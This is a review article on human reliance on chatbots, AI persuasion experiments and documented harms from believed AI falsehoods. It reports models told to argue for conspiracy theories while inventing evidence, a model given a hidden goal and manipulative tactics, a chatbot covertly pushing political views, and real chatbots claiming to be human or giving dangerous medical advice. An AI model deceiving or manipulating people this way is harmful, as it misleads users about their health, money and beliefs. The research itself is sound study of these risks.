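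Arguing back occasionally exposed a false claim. When participants began by disagreeing, the LLM dropped the claim in 11% of conversations. Nearly half of these cases came from one question about a sourdough starter, and GPT-5 never dropped a claim in 702 conversations in the fourth experiment.

The first three experiments used students at one American university, and nobody earned money for right answers. The advisers were also arguing for assigned positions. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer without being told to argue for it may defend it less persistently, or correct itself when a user objects.

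### Why ordinary questions supply so little feedback

If people learn when to doubt a chatbot mainly from feedback, they learn slowly in everyday life. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard to spot at the time. The outcome may come much later, have several possible causes, or never become clear.

Bad advice about health, law or money can be hard to notice. Many symptoms clear up without treatment, so bad medical advice often seems to have worked. A tenant who is wrongly told that they have no legal claim will probably not bring one, and so will never find out that they would have won. A poor pension choice may take decades to show, and a bad investment tip can still make money if the market rises. In each case, the user may end up trusting the chatbot more than its advice deserves.

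### Explanations can hide errors

Without feedback, people have to judge an answer by what they see on the screen. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A cue that makes people more trusting in general will lead them to follow more correct advice and more wrong advice, so an experiment has to measure the two separately.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight yes-or-no style questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right on four of them. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

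| What accompanied the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers had picked facts that most people get wrong, which made Theta's wrong answers sound more plausible than its right ones. Adding an explanation made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, and made them more confident in their final answer. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

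An explanation may hide a wrong answer if it argues only for that answer, and may help people notice the error if it also argues against it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The problems were meant to be too hard for them, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument for the answer accepted 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. With arguments both for and against, the figures were 68% and 47%.

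Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. But in their figures, people who saw the reasoning trace, which is the working that some models write out before they answer, did equally well. They accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, as wide a gap as the two-sided explanation produced, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The two-sided explanation is better where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. With only 25 people in each group, though, the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted amounts to about seven judgements.

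People were also poor judges of which explanations could help them understand how the machine had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for this 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the reasoning trace, even though a different model had written the argument after the answer was produced.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources helped more than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Unlike an explanation, which mainly gives people more of the same chatbot's text to believe, a source lets them check the claim.

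Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but ignored them. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Sources raised people's confidence even when the answer was wrong. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but real chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support the claim or don't exist, and people who never click won't find out.

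The same researchers had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely. They overruled a wrong answer 11 times, seven of those times after checking sources. Asking ChatGPT more questions helped much less. When participants retried each task with prompts such as "explain step by step" or "say why you might be wrong", they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

People seem more likely to notice a wrong answer when the explanation contradicts it. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People still accepted self-contradictory wrong answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, which arose by accident, so some of the difference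 may come from the questions themselves.

### Expressed doubt and familiar names

A chatbot can also help people notice a wrong answer by saying that it isn't sure, but only if it expresses more doubt about its wrong answers than about its right ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people detect false outputs. It cites one study in which explanations worded to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the model was and how accurate it actually was.

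Blanchard and colleagues focus mainly on chatbots that an organisation offers as its own, such as a hospital's medical assistant or a company's customer service bot. A familiar name might make people less careful, since they can reasonably expect an airline's chatbot to know the airline's rules. But the effect of branding is understudied, according to the review. The 18 studies it lists varied cues such as sources, warnings and wording, but none varied the name of the organisation behind the chatbot. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the answer, and only two looked at whether they doubted it. This makes it hard to tell whether a cue fails because it raises no doubt, because people doubt the answer but don't check it, or because they check and miss the error.

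### What people challenge in real conversations

People in experiments may be more careful than usual because they are told to concentrate on getting the answer right. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In about three quarters of these, the user was replying to something they could have checked. In 28.7% of those replies, the user asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer. In the rest, they carried on without any visible objection.

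That figure doesn't measure how often people catch errors, because nobody checked which of the chatbots' answers were wrong. Some users may also have looked things up elsewhere without mentioning it. One collection consists of conversations that people chose to share publicly, which may be unusually interesting or unusually bad. Another LLM sorted the replies. A human reviewer checked samples of those it had labelled as checking or disputing, and about nine in ten labels were correct.

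The chatbots often referred to evidence, with phrases like "according to the official notice", without giving readers a link to check. Phrases that appealed to research, reports or experts appeared in 31.9% of the answers, and written-out web addresses in 1.33%. The saved records may have lost some links that users saw, so the true gap is probably smaller.

Users who questioned a chatbot's answer were slightly more likely to check it, rather than dispute it, when the chatbot had expressed uncertainty. Of 11 features of the answers, this was the only one that clearly separated the two reactions across the whole collection. Scrutiny averaged 28.7%, but it was concentrated in certain conversations, and in many others the user questioned very little.

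### Warnings

The simplest remedy is a line under the chat box saying that AI can make mistakes. Jones and colleagues gave participants a similar warning, telling them that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Participants followed the adviser anyway. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of medical students in which a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much the students followed its diagnostic advice.

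*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three remedies on 400 people and obtained a better result. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the admission test for American law schools, then saw GPT-4o's advice, which was wrong half the time, and answered again. One group saw the advice unaltered. The second saw it with a reminder at the end to verify the information. The third saw it with the words the model had been unsure of in pink or red. The fourth saw an argument that implied an answer without stating it, so they had to work out what the advice was.

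The results below cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% |

All three remedies reduced reliance on wrong advice, but only the reminder did so without also reducing reliance on right advice. It was also the only one to produce a statistically significant improvement in the ratio between the two. This is weak evidence for disclaimers in general. Bo and colleagues compared that ratio 12 times across their tasks, so one result this strong could occur by chance. The four groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. The researchers also warn that people may stop noticing a message that appears under every answer.

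The highlighting marked words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%. This can flag a correct word because several synonyms would do equally well, and it can miss a false statement to which the model gave a high probability. Highlighting lowered people's opinion of the advice on every measure, including how accurate it seemed, but did not reliably help them tell good advice from bad.

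In a second task, people estimated the number of beans in a jar. None of the remedies significantly improved the balance. Implying the answer cut the share of people who moved their estimate at all towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, but it also cut the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%. It also took people nearly twice as long, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Some people seem to have decided that working out the answer wasn't worth the effort.

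The wording of a warning may affect whether people follow an AI system's wrong suggestions. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, had participants sort images of tissue samples for an invented disease, with help from an AI system that made systematic errors. They told one group that the system was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third nothing about its accuracy. Those told about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions, and they also showed less of the system's bias when they later sorted 25 more samples alone. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song had found no difference between stating an error rate and stating the equivalent accuracy, so the effect may depend on the task.

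In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias that people picked up. Their third experiment added a group who worked without AI help, and this group made fewer errors than people who had both the AI system and the warning. In this case, removing the faulty system would have worked better than warning people about it.

Longer warnings can change people's attitudes to chatbots without helping them decide when to rely on one. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested such warnings on 500 people in the context of health information. One group saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. The others read a series of cards about either general or health-specific risks of LLMs, with or without an explanation of how the technology produces those risks. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate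 effect, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

The cards' effects varied between readers. People who already understood AI well were more confident in their decisions after reading the cards than similar people who saw only the disclaimer. Those who understood it less lost more trust but gained no confidence, and people who disliked analytical thinking were less confident than their counterparts in the disclaimer group. Lower trust may still be an improvement, because without the cards, the people who understood LLMs least trusted them most. But Zhou and colleagues measured only what people reported, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have rejected more wrong answers, or more right ones.

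### The cost of doubt

A remedy that makes people doubt wrong answers can make them doubt right ones too. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose a person and a chatbot disagree about a yes-or-no question, so that one of them must be right. Let r be the share of such disagreements in which the chatbot is right, a the share of its right advice that people follow, and b the share of its wrong advice that they reject. Then

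share of final answers that are right = r × a + (1 − r) × b

In the law-school questions, when the chatbot was right in a disagreement, people gave the right answer 66% of the time with unaltered advice and 52% with uncertain words highlighted. When it was wrong, they gave the right answer 44% of the time with unaltered advice and 62% with highlighting. At these rates, highlighting helps only if the chatbot is right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements. If it is right in half of them, highlighting raises the share of right answers from 55% to 57%. If it is right in 90% of them, highlighting lowers the share from about 64% to 53%. These figures are only illustrative, because the drop from 66% to 52% could be partly chance and people might behave differently with a more accurate chatbot.

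They also count every error equally. In 100 disagreements where the chatbot is right 90 times, highlighting would stop people from following about two wrong answers and lead them to reject about 13 right ones. Highlighting would still be worthwhile if following a wrong answer did more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true of a chatbot that tells people their symptoms are harmless, since a needless trip to hospital does far less harm than an untreated aneurysm. But highlighting would raise the same general doubt when the chatbot correctly tells someone to call an ambulance, and rejecting that advice would put them in danger.

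## When a model argues for a falsehood, does it persuade as well as the truth?

A model instructed to defend a falsehood can keep producing arguments for as long as the conversation lasts. People would still have some protection if arguments for true claims persuaded better than arguments for false ones, a difference called the truth advantage. Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only among people who were already confident in their answer, and larger experiments on conspiracy theories showed no consistent advantage when the model was free to lie.

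### The same theories, argued both ways

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the studies, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence. Participants sent only four or five messages on average.

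Using people who are unsure makes the comparison fairer, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, but the results may not apply to either group. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a model that argued for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

The first study, with 1,092 people, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. The second study, with 814 people, used ordinary GPT-4o and had similar results: belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The ordinary safeguards made little difference because the model still tried to argue for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

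The models made false claims more often when they argued for a theory. In the first study, 26.5% of their checkable claims for a theory were false, compared with 11.8% of those against one. With ordinary GPT-4o, the figures were 22.8% and 4.5%. Even so, most of the claims for these mostly false theories were true.

Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth, a difference that the averages obscure. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory tended to persuade many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguments against led a smaller number to more or less abandon it. The same pattern appeared in the fourth study. Part of the difference may be due to the scale, since the average starting belief was 55 and somebody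 who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points.

People also liked the misleading model better. In the first study, they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against their theory. They found it more informative, less adversarial and no more biased. Their trust in AI also rose more, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading model was agreeing with them. Ratings were similar with ordinary GPT-4o. However, the model that argued against the theories came out ahead by 0.23 standard deviations in a pooled analysis of all four studies, so the preference may not extend to newer models.

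### How well a correction works

Everyone who heard the case for a theory received a correction before leaving. They first read that the AI might have given them false information, then talked to a second model, which had the transcript of the earlier conversation and rebutted the false claims in it. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second study began 49% confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the misleading conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

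These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. Participants received it within minutes, along with an admission that they had probably been misled, and it addressed the exact claims they had just read. A swindler's victim may get a correction weeks later, if at all, and may not trust whoever delivers it. Because the researchers owed participants an immediate correction, it is also impossible to tell how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

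### An instruction to tell the truth

In the third study, with 818 people, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in support of a theory fell to 5.9%. Belief rose by only 4.6 points when the model argued for the theory, about two thirds less than before, but still fell by 11.0 points when the model argued against the theory.

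About half of the 7.3-point reduction came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. This happened in 14.8% of conversations, and belief in those fell by 14.4 points. If belief in them had instead risen by the earlier average of 11.9 points, the overall result would have been about 3.9 points higher (0.148 × 26.3). The rest of the reduction came from weaker arguments in the other conversations, which had about 64% of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had without the instruction.

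The remaining effect shows how far a model can mislead people with true statements. It can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or pair two true claims that together imply a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. In the first two studies, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. A fact-checker who checked each claim in such a conversation would find few errors.

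An instruction like this protects people only if whoever runs the model includes it, and someone using a model to spread a conspiracy theory would leave it out, so Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They also treat the third study's results as exploratory because they didn't register that study separately in advance.

### Newer models, and what people would post

The fourth study had 1,272 participants and tested four of the most capable models available at the time, with their normal safeguards in place. Three of the models persuaded people in both directions.

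| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

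OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception. When the researchers told it to argue for a theory, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5%, and refused in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was told to persuade, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly resists such instructions, but ordinary safety training was not enough to make the other three models do so.

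Participants in this study also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. The case for the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in its favour did not clearly change with Gemini 3 Pro, and rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 with Grok 4, though neither rise was statistically significant. In conversations where the model did as instructed, arguments against a theory changed what participants would post about three times as much as arguments for it.

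The researchers think people may be more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, falsehoods from a chatbot will spread less from person to person than the changes in belief suggest, though nobody in the study actually posted anything. Even then, someone who believes a false claim about a medicine can be poisoned without mentioning it to anyone.

People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, as one might expect from the puzzle experiments. But frequent users of AI moved less than others, which complicates the idea that they are the easiest to mislead. Age and political views made no reliable difference.

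### Why apparent facts persuade

The model invented a quarter of its claims but was no less persuasive for it, which suggests that people aren't good at recognising bad evidence. One explanation is that people respond to how many relevant facts they seem to be getting, and can't check those facts in the middle of a conversation.

The main evidence comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one or more of 707 political issues with AI models. They used 19 models across the experiments and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker, whose scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professionals. The experiments show whether the methods that make a model more persuasive also make it less accurate. They don't measure whether people came to believe falsehoods, because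 most political opinions are neither true nor false.

The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to present plenty of facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some better-known techniques, including tying an argument to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point.

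Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose:

- With the instruction to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.
- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.
- Selecting whichever reply another model predicted would be most persuasive raised the persuasiveness of open models by 2.3 points and lowered their accuracy by 2.2.

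The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. However, training models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same, so training on persuasive material does not necessarily make a model less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the persuasive effect to information density, meaning the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, density and persuasion correlated at 0.76, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Density also accounted for 44% of the differences in average persuasion between experimental conditions, but this explains little about why one person changed their mind and another didn't.

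The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the instructions caused the differences in persuasion. But the number of claims may not be the reason, because an instruction to use facts may also change the tone, the length and how well the model answers a person's objections. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested the explanation more directly on 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. They started with an AI conversation that reliably weakened such beliefs, then changed one feature at a time. The effect survived when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person. The effect shrank substantially only when they told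 the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Facts and reasoning therefore seem necessary, but the result for shorter replies suggests that addressing a person's own reasons may matter more than the length of the replies.

Making false claims does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across their other conditions, more inaccurate claims were also not associated with more persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims. The conspiracy studies fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6's share of false claims was less than half of Gemini 3 Pro's, and it raised belief more, although three models are too few to establish a rule. A model that has to make many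 claims probably runs out of good evidence and uses bad evidence instead, which would explain why accuracy falls even though the errors do not make the model more persuasive.

Confidence may also help a model persuade people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for a right or a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans with an incentive to persuade, both when it argued for right answers, which raised people's scores, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered them. The researchers suggest this may be because it expressed more conviction. Unlike the human persuaders, it became less persuasive over repeated interactions, so some people may learn to discount a confident tone.

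### From beliefs to money

A change on a belief scale may not lead to any action, so Akbulut and colleagues gave people a chance to act afterwards. Their 10,101 participants, in the US, the UK and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting participants to favour a riskier fund, and told it either to use manipulative tactics or just to pursue the goal without inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. A comparison group read one-sided cards instead.

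Participants could then sign a petition or ask to consult an adviser. They could also donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, invest it, or exchange it for a trial of a supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented, but participants didn't know that. The sums were at most a few dollars, far below the "significant harm" that the EU's AI Act requires before it prohibits manipulation.

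The table gives odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome with the chatbot by the odds with the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In each cell, the first number is for the model instructed to manipulate and the second is for the model given only a goal. An asterisk marks ratios whose 95% interval includes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held an existing view more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
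| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Committed money | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

In the finance task, 65% of people who had leaned the other way switched to the fund that the manipulative model favoured, compared with 35% of those who read cards. The effect on behaviour was smaller, with 62% staking their bonus, compared with 52% of the card readers. Staking it wasn't necessarily a mistake, since participants understood that the money could double, stay the same or halve.

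The chatbot had far less room to outdo the cards on health than on finance, so the low figures for health don't show that people are hard to mislead about their health. The health cards imitated reviews from other users and were persuasive on their own. They strengthened the existing view of 58% of readers who were neutral or already leaned that way, whereas the finance cards did so for only 17%. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because its safeguards made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

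Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action in the health and policy tasks, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from American and British volunteers, so the findings may not hold elsewhere.

The researchers also used another LLM to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. Yet the two models did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour on policy.

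One likely reason is that both models could make the same one-sided case, and those arguments may account for most of the persuasion. People also changed their views less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations that disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Because tactics may work in opposite directions, their total count is a poor predictor of persuasion. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to fear because someone is already resisting. The count is also unreliable for borderline cases, where the LLM agreed with human reviewers only 57% of the time.

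In the finance task, though, instructions to manipulate led more people to hold their existing view more strongly, and in the health task they led more people to switch sides. The researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations, so it isn't clear what the model did differently.

### How much of this happens outside experiments?

These experiments paid people to talk to a chatbot about a set subject, so their results may overstate the danger. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more natural situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject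 came up naturally.

Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, the first effect would be a shift of about one percentage point and the second a shift of about 21.

The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned. This happened even though the researchers had chosen a topic related to work and money and later added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. Rarity only partly explains the small effect, which was still only an estimated 0.068 among people who did receive the message. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words on the subject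 per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

A more determined company might be more persuasive, since Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions mild. But they also paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably created more opportunities to bring up politics than normal use would. Their result is good evidence that slipping a political message into unrelated conversations works poorly. It is much less relevant to people who ask a chatbot for advice, since they raise the subject themselves.

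Payment may also matter less than it seems. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues could collect their fee after two exchanges, but they stayed for seven on average. It is unclear whether people would do the same without an invitation to a study, and the researchers call this perhaps the most important limit on real-world persuasion.

Another reason for doubt is that most experiments measure beliefs straight after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect on their political opinions remained. This fading matters a great deal for a campaign that persuades voters too long before an election, but less for a decision that someone makes the same day.

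People outside an experiment also hear from friends, news reports and other chatbots, and the corrections in the conspiracy studies show how much of a false argument's effect an opposing message can undo. But competing messages protect people only if they arrive before the decision. People hear many of them on a contested political question, but someone who privately asks about their own symptoms or tax return may hear only one answer.

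Models can also correct false beliefs. *Generative AI as a tool for truth* (Bonnefon and Bago) describes a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot argued with more than 2,000 people about conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief fell by 20% on average and was still lower two months later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, when hardly any facts were available. In both, a conversation with a model lowered belief in conspiracy theories about the event by about seven points out of 100, compared with a chat about something else. In the Trump experiment, the model relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories, and more on urging caution while so little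 was known.

The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the debunking model were less likely to suspect that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church, but belief in conspiracy theories in general was slightly lower.

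These benefits could outweigh the harm if chatbots argue against falsehoods much more often than for them. That seems likely when nobody has told a model to mislead, but none of these experiments measured how often ordinary conversations lead people toward or away from false beliefs.

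## Have believed falsehoods injured or killed people?

At least one man has poisoned himself after consulting a chatbot, and blood tests confirmed the poisoning. Another man died after setting out to meet a chatbot that had claimed to be a real woman. A man who nearly died and the parents of two people who died are suing OpenAI, and all of them blame ChatGPT's medical advice.

The evidence is much stronger in some of these cases than in others. Doctors described the poisoning in a medical journal, and Reuters reported the second death using chat transcripts. No court has yet ruled on the allegations in the lawsuits.

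Other lawsuits allege that a chatbot encouraged someone's suicide. Those are cases of harm through belief only if a false factual claim led to the death.

### Clinically documented: three months of sodium bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. A blood test seemed to show far too much chloride, but his other results were inconsistent with that. With help from poison control specialists, his doctors concluded that the test was probably registering bromide as chloride, which is chemically similar. A bromide test measured 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

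During his first day in hospital he became more paranoid and had hallucinations. He tried to escape, and the doctors held him against his will. They gave him fluids and an antipsychotic, and he recovered over three weeks. Two weeks after leaving hospital he was still well without medication.

Once he had improved, he explained that he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) is bad for health, but had found only material about cutting down on sodium. He decided to cut out chloride instead, as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

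The medical evidence leaves little doubt that bromide made him ill, but it is much less certain what ChatGPT told him, because the doctors never saw his chat logs. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors thought was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. If so, ChatGPT may have told him something true that became dangerous when he applied it to food.

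The doctors also asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. Its answer included bromide and mentioned that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. The patient could therefore have received a misleading answer, but this test does not show that he did. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* later stated as fact that the chatbot suggested replacing chloride with bromide, which the doctors could not establish.

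The man's own ideas also played a part. He had studied nutrition at college, distilled his own water, kept to a very restrictive diet, and came up with the plan to give up chloride himself. But the doctors thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* (2025), the company pointed to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

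### Reported from transcripts: a visit to a woman who did not exist

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue fell near a car park in New Brunswick, New Jersey, while hurrying in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train. He injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support. He had been on his way to visit "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta runs on Facebook Messenger. According to Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025), the chatbot had repeatedly told him during romantic chats that it was a real woman, and had invited him to its apartment and given him an address.

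The transcripts his family gave Reuters are direct evidence of the false claim, and the packed suitcase suggests that he believed it. Longreads, a site that recommends magazine journalism, notes that he was 76 and had declined mentally since a stroke in 2017. Most people would probably not have believed the chatbot, but a false output can still be dangerous to the few who are likely to accept it.

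Without the invitation, he would have had no reason to make that journey, but the fall was an accident that could have happened on any hurried trip at night. The chatbot's claim therefore led to his death less directly than bromide led to the other man's psychosis.

Meta had designed the chatbot to play a human character, so this falsehood was not an ordinary hallucination. Reuters read an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what its chatbots could say, and found no rule against a chatbot telling users it was a real person or proposing to meet them. One of the document's examples of acceptable output was a chatbot saying that advanced colon cancer is typically treated with healing crystals. Chats did begin with a notice that information might be inaccurate. Meta declined to comment on Wongbandue's death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real.

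### Alleged: a pastor who stayed in his recliner

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI on July 22, 2026 (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). His complaint quotes many of his conversations, which makes much more of the wording available than in the bromide case. But the complaint gives only his side, and his lawyers chose the excerpts.

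According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he began using ChatGPT in June 2024 and at first asked mostly about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, it told him to consult a healthcare provider. The complaint alleges that as he used ChatGPT more, it gave such reminders less often and offered him treatment plans and supplement doses.

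On June 8, 2025, Winters became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop. An emergency crew examined him and said he seemed stable. At home, he described his symptoms to ChatGPT, which attributed them to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It assured him he was right to rest in his recliner. Two days later he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph of the floor between him and his chair, and it explained how to scoot back.

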